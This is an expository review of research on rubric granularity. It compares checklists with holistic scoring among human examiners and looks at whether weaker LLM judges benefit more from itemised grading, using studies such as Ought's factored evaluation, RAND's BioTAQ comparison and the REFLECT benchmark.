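Even a perfect judge will give the wrong score if the rubric omits something important. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published rubrics for essays commonly have six to twelve criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. University teachers described work that was brilliant overall without being outstanding on each criterion, and work that did well on every criterion but was mediocre overall. Sadler suggests testing whether a list is complete by looking for both kinds of work.

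Narrower criteria do not guarantee better coverage. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared judges on HealthBench's general criteria, which many questions share, and its specific criteria, which are written for a single question. The judges agreed much more on the specific ones, but a specific criterion can catch an error only if someone thought to write it.

Wrong weights cause a similar problem. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria with weights chosen by finance experts. When all of them apply, the file extension counts for 0.08% of the score and the accuracy of the final calculation for 10.36%. With equal weights, the file extension would count almost ten times as much as the experts intended, and the calculation about a thirteenth as much. Splitting can distort weights by accident if someone divides one criterion into five and gives each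 part the original number of points, which makes the criterion's total weight five times what it was.

Uneven weights also make averaging less effective at reducing noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the effective number of criteria as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one criterion has 10% of the weight and ninety others have 1% each, the 91 criteria average out independent noise only as well as about 53 equally weighted ones. Uneven weights may still be the right choice, since equal weights would reduce the noise but measure the wrong thing.

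The verdicts on individual criteria cannot determine how much weight each criterion should get. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use these verdicts to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. But if every answer includes a safety warning, a criterion that checks for one doesn't separate the answers, even though the warning may be the most important part of them.

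### When is a coarser rubric enough?

A coarser rubric is enough when the judge is as accurate on merged items as on single ones. This comparison depends on how the judge scores a merged item.

Suppose the judge gives ten of the criteria in the first example a joint score between 0 and 1. Ten separate verdicts have a standard error of 0.119 if their mistakes are independent, so the joint score is at least as good if its random error is no larger than that and its bias is no worse. If the correlation between mistakes, *r*, is 0.1, the standard error of the ten verdicts rises to 0.164, and the joint score can have more random error and still match them. Correlated mistakes therefore strengthen the case for merging criteria, because each extra verdict adds less information.

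Suppose an evaluator using pass/fail verdicts replaces 400 criteria with 40 broader ones, and the work still meets 20% of them. If accuracy stays at 83%, the bias stays at ten points. The standard error triples from 0.019 to 0.059 when mistakes are independent, but only rises from 0.120 to 0.131 when *r* is 0.1. If accuracy on the broader criteria is 75%, the expected score rises to 0.35 and the bias to fifteen points.

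A more capable judge can use a coarser rubric only if it is also more accurate on the merged items. A judge that grades 95% of single items and 94% of merged items correctly could do without most of the division, but one that grades 95% and 77% correctly would lose 18 percentage points of accuracy when the items are merged.

A large judge may tolerate a vague rubric without applying it accurately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to write rubrics and wrote more precise criteria for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters than for judges with up to 32 billion, which tolerated vague ones. That difference seems to support coarser rubrics for stronger judges, but the models trained on the small judge's grades turned out better.

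### Missing knowledge and unstated standards

Once the items are merged, how much the evaluator still has to write down depends on whether the omitted text contains knowledge or a choice.

A more capable judge can supply more of the facts and reasoning itself, such as why someone far from a hospital needs different advice from someone already in one. But it can't work out the choices made in writing a rubric, such as the weights in *PaperBench*. A judge couldn't infer from medical knowledge alone that the physicians gave 7 points to advice about the umbilical cord and 10 to urgent transfer.

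*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a task "indeterminate" when ambiguous criteria or principled disagreement leave more than one correct rating. A judge may still guess the intended standard if most people in a field share it, but not if several standards are equally defensible.

An experiment that removes the rubric usually removes both the knowledge it supplies and the choices it settles. When Lin removed it, scores rose, the judges' marks diverged, and reasoning effort began to matter again. The effect of reasoning effort suggests that the judges lacked knowledge, because they now had to work out the answers themselves. Either loss could have made the marks diverge.

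Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on seven sets of work with graded scales, which looks more like the effect of an unstated standard. The gap was especially clear on essays by people learning English, where human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases and none of the three language models tested in the main runs did so in more than 4.2%. The pattern persisted with more reasoning and with more expensive models. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' rubric, such as how much to forgive small errors, but they inferred this after seeing the results. They also could not explain why one specialised judging model, using the same rubric, came within half a percentage point of the raters' own accuracy on the essays.

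They propose several ways to find out. One is to give the judges an example essay for each level, or the instructions the human raters used. Another is to give the judges' rubric to untrained people. If those people also mark the essays too low, the rubric is probably missing something the trained raters knew.

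## What happens when human graders use checklists instead of overall ratings?

Checklists don't consistently improve human grading. When markers give essays separate scores, they agree more in some studies and less in others. In clinical examinations, examiners agree about equally well with checklists and broad ratings, but broad ratings are sometimes better at distinguishing skilled candidates from beginners. Few studies vary both the grader's expertise and the rubric. In the clearest of them, novices gained more from the broader scale than experts did, the opposite of what the remark in *PaperBench* would suggest.

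### Marking essays

In 2007, Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics and concluded that rubrics make marking more consistent, especially when they are analytic, specific to the task, and accompanied by example answers or training for the markers. Rubrics alone did not make marks more valid. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) points out that most of the assessments in the review still fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability.

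Jönsson and Balan ran their own experiment with 24 teachers, who graded four 12-year-olds on four pieces of English writing each. They randomly assigned 13 teachers to grade each piece as it arrived over a semester and then choose an overall grade. The other 11 received all the work at once and gave only an overall grade. Teachers who graded each piece agreed on 66% of the overall grades (kappa 0.60), compared with 46% (kappa 0.41) for the others. But both groups ranked the pupils in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. Grading the pieces separately mostly helped teachers agree on how high to mark, and did less to help them agree on who wrote better. The experiment divided the work by assignment, not by criterion, so it is only indirect evidence about rubrics.

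Other comparisons found more agreement with holistic scoring, or no difference. In Barkaoui (2007), *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, four teachers in Tunisia marked 24 essays and agreed with each other more when they used a holistic scale than when they used one that scored several traits. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, collected marks for university essays over four years. Each essay had two markers, who both gave it a holistic and an analytic score. The two kinds of score did not differ significantly, whichever written guidance the markers had. Experienced markers came closer to the final grade than less experienced ones, but if their opinions counted for more in the final grade, some of that agreement would be automatic.

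Even experienced markers often give different scores to the same work. In a later experiment by Barkaoui, which Jeong (2019) describes in *Writing scale effects on raters*, experienced markers gave exactly the same score in 26% of cases and novices in 20%. Royal-Dawson and Baird trained 57 markers, from graduates with no teaching experience to experienced examiners, who all marked the same 98 students' work. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most questions, but people who had never taught were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare reading task and the writing tasks. Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) found in *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* that undergraduates can also learn to agree substantially with their instructor, especially with training and a good rubric.

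Jeong had two specialists in language assessment and two teachers mark 20 essays with a yes-or-no scale and with an analytic scale that covered the same qualities. With the yes-or-no scale, the markers were more consistent and differed less in severity. The change of scale affected the teachers' marks more than the specialists', which fits the idea that less expert graders depend more on the rubric. But each group had only two people, so one unusual marker could produce this result. In the first set of essays, only one of the teachers gave significantly different scores with the two scales.

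Rubrics can also reduce the influence of things that should not affect a mark. ASCD's *Can rubrics reduce grading bias* describes an experiment in which teachers read a story by a seven- or eight-year-old. Half read a version that mentioned a brother called Dashawn and half read one that called him Connor, to suggest that the child was Black or white. When teachers only had to say whether the writing was below, at or above the expected level for the child's year, they were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the "Dashawn" version as at the expected level than the "Connor" version. When they used a rubric, the gap almost disappeared.

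English exam boards have tried to make essay marking more reliable by writing detailed descriptions of each level. This has worked less well than the boards hoped, according to *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026). Detailed schemes also take so long to apply that usually only one person marks each essay. Walland and Benton cite earlier evidence that several people marking holistically can be more reliable than one person marking analytically. They tried a simpler scheme in which markers choose a level for each objective but not a position within that level. The time saved could allow a second or third marker, though recent studies have found smaller benefits from double marking than older ones did.

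### Clinical examinations

Most direct comparisons come from medicine. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations. At each one, an examiner watches them do a task, such as taking a medical history from an actor or stitching a wound. The examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or fills in a global rating scale, usually by scoring several broad qualities, such as efficiency of movement, from 1 to 5. A global scale is coarser than a checklist, but it is seldom a single overall rating.

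Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, at eight stations. Two qualified surgeons marked each performance. One filled in a checklist and then a global scale, while the other used only a global scale. Inter-station reliability (how consistently the examination ranks the same people from one station to the next) was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global scale that followed a checklist, and 0.85 for the global scale alone.

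They also checked whether the scores reflected the residents' level of training. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in training level, and adding the same examiner's global ratings raised this to 71%. The pattern was very similar when they compared the scores with independent assessments of the finished operations. Filling in a checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or more valid. But all the examiners were surgeons, so the experiment can't show whether someone with less expertise would have needed the checklist.

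A 2015 systematic review was more favourable to checklists. It found 45 studies that had used both checklists and overall ratings to assess health professionals in simulations, and it pooled estimates of three kinds of reliability.

| Reliability | What it compares | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Different examiners' scores for the same performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Inter-item | Different items scored for the same performance | 0.66 | 0.92 |
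| Inter-station | The same candidate's scores at different stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with one another about equally well with either instrument. Scores on global scales were much more consistent across items, but this is hard to interpret because a halo effect could also produce it. Their greater consistency across stations is better evidence, since candidates usually meet a new examiner at each station. But those estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.56 to 0.77 for checklists and 0.73 to 0.85 for global scales. Scores from the two instruments had a correlation of 0.76, so they mostly measured the same thing.

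A single overall rating can be as reliable as a detailed checklist. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) assessed 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others at the same exam stations with one global rating per station. Reliability between examiners and between stations was the same for both methods, and scores from both agreed about equally well with scores on a multiple-choice test.

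### Novice and expert examiners

*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) tested both checklists and global rating scales with both experienced and novice examiners. Six experienced examiners in Calgary and six novices in Edinburgh watched the same recordings of 12 veterinary students at four stations: putting a halter on a cow, bandaging a horse, stitching skin, and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. The checklists had 8 to 40 yes-or-no items, and the global scales had six to eight qualities scored from 1 to 5.

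| Examiners | Reliability with checklist | Reliability with global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Novice | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The global scale's advantage was larger for the novices (0.28) than for the experienced examiners (0.10). This is the opposite of what we would expect if less expert graders needed a finer rubric to mark reliably.

The figures are generalisability coefficients, which treat real differences between students as signal and everything that changes a student's standing from one examiner or station to another as noise. With six examiners and four stations:

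reliability = S / (S + E/6 + T/4 + R/24)

*S* is the variance between students, *E* is the variance from examiners disagreeing about particular students, *T* is the variance from students doing better at some stations than others, and *R* is the remaining variance. For the novices' checklists, this gives 17.8 / (17.8 + 0 + 20.8 + 4.2), or 0.42.

*E* was zero, so these novices had no lasting disagreements about which students were better. Their checklists were unreliable mainly because they showed only small overall differences between students, and these differences shifted from station to station. The experienced examiners' checklists showed much larger differences (*S* = 47.2) between the same students on the same recordings. Reliability rose with the global scale mostly because *S* also rose, to 54.5 for the novices and 88.1 for the experienced examiners.

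A weakness of the design is that everyone filled in the checklist first, which may have improved the novices' global ratings by teaching them what to look for. Regehr and colleagues found no such benefit for surgeons, but beginners may have more to learn from a checklist. The experienced examiners had also trained with checklists before, and the global scales included qualities that the checklists left out, such as economy of time and movement. Read and colleagues suggest using checklists to train examiners to use the global scales.

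The choice of instrument affects the cost of an examination because it changes how many stations are needed. Read and colleagues estimated that, with one experienced examiner per station, the global scale would pass a reliability of 0.7 with five stations, while the checklist would reach only 0.68 with twelve.

### Skilled work can score badly on a checklist

Experts often skip steps that beginners have to take one at a time. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors. Each person interviewed two actors playing patients with psychiatric problems. The practising doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

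A checklist for a patient interview typically gives a point for each question the candidate asks, so a doctor who needs fewer questions to reach a diagnosis scores lower. It may also give no points for explaining, showing empathy and summarising what the patient has said, although these take up about a third of an expert's interview. Here the detailed rubric was less valid because its items did not cover what made the experts good.

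Some later results follow the same pattern, but less strongly. In *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* (2026), novice and expert surgeons averaged 9.4 and 10.0 on the checklist and 18.9 and 23.5 on the global scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference in global scores came close (p = 0.06). In a larger test of internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years, scores rose with training equally on both instruments at 13 of 27 stations. At only one station, the global ratings rose with training but the checklist scores did not. A well-designed checklist can therefore measure growing skill, at least among people still in training.

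A checklist may also be harder to apply to skilled work. *Using Kane's framework to build an assessment tool* reports that expert examiners agreed moderately on novices' ultrasound technique but poorly on that of more skilled clinicians. A similar problem could arise in *PaperBench* when an agent gets the right result by a method the rubric's writers did not expect. Such cases may become more common as agents improve, whether a human or a model does the grading.

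### More items and more things to watch

The length of a checklist seems to matter less than the variety of things an examiner has to watch for. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) had 57 emergency physicians watch recordings of four ten-minute consultations. Each physician used a checklist of 20 core items for two of the recordings and a 40-item checklist, which added 20 less important items, for the other two. A panel had already agreed on the correct marks after watching the recordings repeatedly, so the experiment measured accuracy as well as agreement between physicians.

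On the core items, the physicians were right 85.6% of the time with the short checklists and 84.5% with the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy varied far more between individual physicians, from 72.5% to 92.2%. Checklist length may still matter for less expert observers. In an earlier study that Hurley and colleagues cite, the actors who played the patients also filled in the checklists, and their accuracy was related to checklist length, which ranged from 5 to 30 items. The actors had to perform while observing, which may also explain why length mattered.

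Tavares and colleagues varied how many broad skills examiners had to rate. Paravattil and Wilby (2019) review their experiments in *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*. Senior students who rated two skills noticed more relevant behaviour, separated good performances from poor ones better, and agreed with each other more than students who rated seven. Experienced examiners in a second experiment also agreed more when they rated two skills. So expertise did not remove the difficulty of watching for many things at once, although the two experiments do not show whether it reduced that difficulty.

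A third experiment divided six skills among three examiners. Each watched the whole performance but rated only two skills, and the resulting scores were more reliable than those from examiners who rated all six. This also took three people's time instead of one person's.

There is only weak evidence for the obvious explanation, that rating fewer skills is less tiring. Tavares and colleagues measured mental effort by strapping a vibrating device to the examiners' arms and timing how quickly they switched it off, and by asking them how hard the task felt. Neither measure differed between examiners who rated two skills and those who rated seven.

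### Judging one step of an argument

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, divided judgement much further, in an approach it called factored evaluation. It wanted to find out whether many people who each see very little could together check work that is too large or difficult for any one of them. If so, people might be able to supervise AI systems whose work they could not assess as a whole.

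Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues reported one of Ought's experiments in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid.

This sometimes worked, because arguments for false claims often had to include an implausible step that participants could spot without having read the review. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Saunders and colleagues called the method brittle even for arguments with one to five steps.

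Even a short argument can fail this way because every step must hold, so one wrong verdict is enough to reject a sound argument.

Some steps also cannot be judged without the rest of the text. Suppose someone argues that a critic liked a comedy, and quotes the review calling it "the funniest film of the year". The quotation looks convincing, but in the next sentence the critic writes that it was a terrible year for comedies. Someone who sees only the quotation has to guess whether it supports the claim.

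Tavares and colleagues divided the questions among their examiners but let each examiner see the whole performance, whereas Ought also divided the evidence. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that giving a grader fewer questions is safer than showing the grader less of the work. When a repository is large, the *PaperBench* judge gets fewer questions and also sees less of the work.

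Saunders and colleagues expected that larger arguments, kinds of evidence beyond direct quotation, and different instructions for participants would improve the results. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out factored evaluation, but it gives no example of many narrow judgements replacing one informed judgement.

### How far do model judges resemble human graders?

Human graders and language models share some weaknesses. Both show halo effects, as Sunkavalli found with essays, and both tend to be lenient. The physicians in the checklist-length experiment usually gave the candidate credit when in doubt, much as Zhu's judge did with science answers.

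Halo effects could distort scores more when a language model is the judge. A candidate in a clinical examination meets several examiners, so one examiner's liking for a confident manner affects only one station. An AI benchmark often uses the same judge for every task. If that judge favours long answers, it will favour the same wordy system throughout, and this bias will make the scores look reliable across tasks.

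A tired examiner may mark the last candidate of the day less carefully than the first, but a model that starts each grading in a new call has no memory of the earlier ones. The model can also refer back to a written answer repeatedly, while an examiner may see a performance only once. Too many criteria in one prompt can still affect a model's verdicts, so rating fewer things at a time may also help models, even if fatigue isn't the reason.

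Human graders are also less consistent with themselves than current models. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), graders with a shared rubric marked one assignment twice without being told. Of the 22 who did not notice, only one gave it the same grades for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation both times. The two models in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues seldom changed their verdicts. If a checklist helps mainly by making graders more consistent, it would help these models less, because their remaining errors are more likely to be the same each time.

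The comparison between human graders and model judges is weakest for expertise. An experienced human marker usually knows the subject and has also learned how strict to be from colleagues, training sessions and past marking. The novices in the veterinary study lacked experience with this kind of examination, but did not necessarily lack veterinary knowledge. A more capable model also lacks this marking practice. Showing a model essays that an examination board has already marked may therefore be more like giving a human marker extra experience than switching to a stronger model is.

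## Do weaker judges gain more from itemised grading than stronger ones?

Weaker judges sometimes gain more, but not reliably. The best evidence comes from a set of biology questions, where itemised grading cut the least accurate judge's error by two fifths and slightly raised the most accurate judge's. On other tasks, it made both weak and strong judges less accurate. In a test with faulty research reports, separate scoring dimensions usually helped the stronger judges more.

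### Measuring the interaction

The quantity at issue is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. If a study measures error, so that lower numbers are better, the calculation is:

gain = error with one overall score − error with itemised grading

interaction = gain for the weaker judge − gain for the stronger judge

The interaction is positive if the weaker judge gains more, as we would expect from the remark in *PaperBench*. If a study measures accuracy, the two terms in the first line swap places.

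A positive interaction doesn't mean itemised grading is worth using. If it raises the weaker judge's error by 0.02 and the stronger judge's by 0.05, the interaction is 0.03, even though both judges got worse. An evaluator therefore needs to know each judge's gain as well as the difference between the two.

The difference between two judges' gains is harder to estimate than either gain alone because it combines four measurements, one for each judge with and without itemised grading, and each has its own random error. If the four are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the difference is twice that of one measurement. A study can therefore be large enough to show that itemised grading helps one judge, but too small to show that it helps that judge more than another.

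### A large interaction on biology questions

Dev and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, compared five grading methods across several judges. The main judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the smaller "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | The judge reads the experts' full scoring guide and gives one score in one call |
| List of items | The judge gives 0 or 1 for each item in the guide, in a separate call each time, and a program adds up the points |
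| Criteria decomposition | Another model turns the guide into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and a program chooses their weights |
| Metaprompting | A model rewrites the guide with more explicit rules and examples, and the judge still gives one score |
| Prompt optimisation | A program searches for instructions that reduce the judge's error on artificial examples |

They tested these methods on four sets of work that people had already graded:

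- BioTAQ has 48 questions about biology techniques. A small language model wrote the answers, and three biologists with doctorates graded them against lists of 1 to 22 items.
- TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's online system. A biologist scored each attempt from 0 to 6.
- HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people each marked whether the model had complied, which gives a total from 0 to 3.
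- PERSUADE has 235 argumentative essays by school students, with expert scores from 1 to 6.

The list-of-items method suits BioTAQ because the biologists' own guide gave one point per item. The table shows the normalised mean absolute error for each judge.

| Judge on BioTAQ | Single rubric | List of items | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.108 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.027 |
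| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | −0.024 |

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1, the interaction is 0.108 − (−0.024), or 0.132. On a ten-item question, that is about 1.3 marks. The gains also fall steadily from the least accurate judge to the most accurate.

The guide's content stayed the same, so the gain came from dividing the grading, not from giving the judge more information. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models perform poorly when one prompt contains many criteria. The list method also graded each item in its own call, which may have an effect separate from that of the number of verdicts.

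Itemised grading made the choice of judge much less important. The best and worst judges were 0.143 apart with the single rubric but only 0.019 apart with the list. But no judge using the list was as accurate as GPT-4.1 with the single rubric. Itemising these questions therefore made sense for an evaluator who could afford only Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not for one with access to GPT-4.1.

The estimate is uncertain because there were only 48 questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 95% confidence intervals barely overlap, at 0.207 to 0.323 with the single rubric and 0.109 to 0.208 with the list. For each of the other judges, the two intervals overlap heavily. If we treat the four errors used to calculate the interaction as independent, the published intervals imply a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.23 for the interaction.

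Even this range may be too favourable, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 are the most extreme pair of the five judges. Choosing judges by their single-rubric error can also bias the comparison. If chance raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's single-rubric error, it would make the model look weaker and also make its gain from itemised grading look larger.

Comparing each mini model with its full-sized version avoids this problem, because we know which is smaller without looking at the errors. The interaction is 0.040 for the GPT-4.1 pair and 0.042 for the GPT-4o pair. The smaller judge gains more in both pairs, but these interactions are less than a third of 0.132 and could easily be due to chance.

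Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a weak judge in general. On the essays, all five judges had single-rubric errors between 0.119 and 0.136. On TwistDNA, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was 0.060, well below GPT-4o mini's 0.105. Its trouble on BioTAQ may have come more from the biology or the long lists than from its overall capability.

### Results that do not fit

On the other three sets, itemised grading did not reduce any judge's error. The next table shows the gain from the list of items on BioTAQ and TwistDNA, and from criteria decomposition on HarmBench and PERSUADE. A negative gain means the judge got worse.

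| Judge | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.108 | −0.021 | −0.254 | −0.044 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.027 | −0.026 | −0.105 | −0.038 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.016 | −0.045 | −0.104 | −0.014 |
| GPT-4o | −0.015 | −0.031 | −0.091 | −0.036 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.024 | −0.048 | −0.137 | −0.002 |
| Interaction, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 | 0.132 | 0.027 | −0.117 | −0.042 |
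| Average interaction, mini and full-sized models | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.010 | −0.007 |

On TwistDNA, the interaction is slightly positive only because the list raised GPT-4.1's error a little more than it raised the smaller judges' errors. GPT-4.1's error more than doubled, from 0.038 to 0.086. Its original error was less than a quarter of a point on the six-point scale, so it had almost no room to improve, but GPT-4o mini had more room and also got worse. One possible reason the list increased errors is that the steps in an order depend on one another. A judge that considers them in separate calls could give credit for placing an order while denying that the agent had prepared it correctly.

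On HarmBench, decomposition hurt Claude 3.5 Haiku far more than GPT-4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error with decomposition was 0.387, higher than the 0.346 that Prometheus, an older specialised judge model, had with the single rubric. The essay results show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

Criteria decomposition changes much more than the number of verdicts, so its failure is weak evidence against itemised grading. OpenAI o4-mini invented the sub-criteria, and a program set their weights using 85 artificial examples. For HarmBench, this produced three criteria with three sub-criteria each, whereas the human graders had judged only whether the model complied with the harmful request. If the model refuses but discusses the topic, its response should score zero, but a weighted average of nine scores may give it partial credit.

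Metaprompting tests the other meaning of "finer", since it adds written detail but the judge still gives one score. On BioTAQ, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error by only 0.005 and raised every other judge's error, including GPT-4.1 mini's by 0.040 and GPT-4.1's by 0.009. So on the same questions, the smaller judges benefited from separate decisions but hardly at all from more instructions. On HarmBench, the rewritten guide raised every judge's error from at most 0.146 to at least 0.436, though this may reflect that particular rewrite more than the effect of detail in general.

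Dev and colleagues tried their weakest judges, Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano, only with the single rubric. Trying them with a list of items too would have tested the claim over a wider range of capability. The five main judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the study left out reasoning models because of those models' cost and variable output. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, but for small models or long lists they suggest trying the list of items and checking it against the single rubric.

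### Test answers that favour specific criteria

Dhole and Agichtein compared four levels of rubric detail, using judges of several sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family, and their results favoured question-specific criteria. They describe this advantage as consistent across the judges but do not analyse whether it shrinks as the judges grow, so we can't tell from their results whether weaker judges gain more.

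The way the bad answers were made also favours question-specific criteria. Each judge had to prefer a good answer, written by a physician, to a bad one, written by a language model. That model was told to answer a HealthBench question by following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions.

If the question is the one about labour at a rural health post and the random criteria come from a question about migraines, the model might write a clear, polite answer that recommends a dark room and a headache diary. This answer could score as well as the physician's under a general heading such as communication quality, but it would fail the criterion about arranging an urgent transfer. It is bad mainly because it meets the criteria for a different question, and the labour question's own criteria can detect that.

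Real mistakes may be different. For example, an answer might cover every topic in the rubric but get a dose wrong. Question-specific criteria might then have a smaller advantage, or none if the rubric had no criterion about the dose.

General criteria also produced many ties, because the judges often marked them as met in both answers. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six total scores, while fourteen criteria with different weights allow far more. Some of the advantage of specific criteria may therefore come from a finer scale, and a stronger judge cannot break a tie if both answers meet all five general criteria.

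Dhole and Agichtein used a judge with only four billion parameters for most of their later tests. They gave it one criterion at a time, and noted that giving all the verdicts at once might require a larger model. This fits Dev and colleagues' explanation for BioTAQ, but neither group tested that explanation directly.

### Research reports with planted faults

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found several cases in which stronger judges gained more. They tested whether judges can spot faults in the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. A language model edited one step of an agent's work or one passage of its report to introduce a known fault, such as a claim that its source doesn't support. Two people with graduate-level training checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original.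 The benchmark pairs each original with its edited version, and has 140 pairs for faults in reasoning, 132 for faults in tool use and 200 for faults in the report.

Each judge scored the original and the edited version separately. It was credited with detecting the fault only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a mistake. When grading the whole work, none of the 14 judges in the main test detected more than 55% of the faults in any of the three groups.

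Wang and colleagues then showed four of these judges either the whole work or a small piece of it, and asked for either one overall score or separate scores on several dimensions, which the researchers averaged. For reports, the dimensions included relevance, factual accuracy and expression. The table shows the percentage of faults each judge detected.

| Judge | Whole, overall score | Whole, dimensions | Piece, overall score | Piece, dimensions |
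|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 0.7 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| **Reports** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |

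Seeing a smaller piece helped every judge in every condition. The two stronger judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually gained more than the two Qwen models. On reports with dimensions, for example, the stronger judges gained an average of 20.9 points and the Qwen models 12.8. The exception was reports with an overall score, where the Qwen models gained 19.0 points and the stronger judges 6.8.

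These gains come mostly from showing the judge less of the work at a time. A judge given only the piece with the altered passage doesn't have to find one bad step in a long record. A real evaluator doesn't know where the fault is, so they would have to judge every piece and then combine the results. Some faults are also harder to see in a small piece. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing shallow reflection, or a report that had drifted off its topic, when they saw the whole work.

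The scoring dimensions are closer to what we usually mean by a more detailed rubric. On pieces of reports, they added 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but about 8 for each Qwen model. On pieces of reasoning, they made almost no difference to the stronger judges' results and lowered the Qwen models' by 5.7 and 12.9 points. On whole reports, however, Qwen3-32B gained the most, at 25.0 points.

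Wang and colleagues argue that grading by dimension is harder than forming one opinion, because the judge has to read a long record, keep similar dimensions apart, and use several scales consistently. A judge that can't do this reliably may just add noise. Asking the judge to reason in writing before scoring also made dimensions more helpful, but mainly for stronger judges grading reports.

Ties complicate the comparison because they count as wrong answers. A judge that gave every work the same score would be right 0% of the time, while one that gave random scores without ties would be right 50% of the time. An average over several dimensions can take more values than a single overall score, so it may break ties without detecting more faults. This could explain some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 23.2% to 56.9%, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

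Which judge is stronger also depends on the kind of fault. In the main test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B detected 45.7% of reasoning faults, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.4, but only 27.3% of tool-use faults, compared with 50.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 53.0% of tool-use faults but only 19.3% of reasoning faults. Studies that rank judges by size or general reputation may put them in the wrong order for a given task.

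### When a judge is too weak to benefit

The results for the biology questions and the research reports seem to conflict. One explanation is that itemised grading helps most when a judge can assess the individual items correctly but not the answer as a whole. Three imaginary judges illustrate this.

| Judge | Accuracy on the whole | Accuracy on single items | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
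| Middling | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Strong | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The answer depends on which judges a study compares. Comparing the middling judge with the strong one would give an interaction of 22 points, meaning the weaker of the two gains more, while comparing the weak judge with the middling one would give −23 points, meaning the stronger of the two gains more.

On BioTAQ, Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved like the middling judge. It graded the lists badly in one go but did almost as well as the others when it only had to check whether an answer contained a particular item. In the research-agent test, the Qwen models were closer to the weak judge, at least when they scored reasoning on separate dimensions. GPT-4o mini may also have been a weak judge in the *PaperBench* test, since it marked many small requirements hardly better than chance.

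The kind of criterion probably also affects how much a finer rubric helps the judge. An item such as "names the correct enzyme" replaces a difficult judgement with an easier one, but a dimension such as relevance adds another judgement that may be as difficult as the original.

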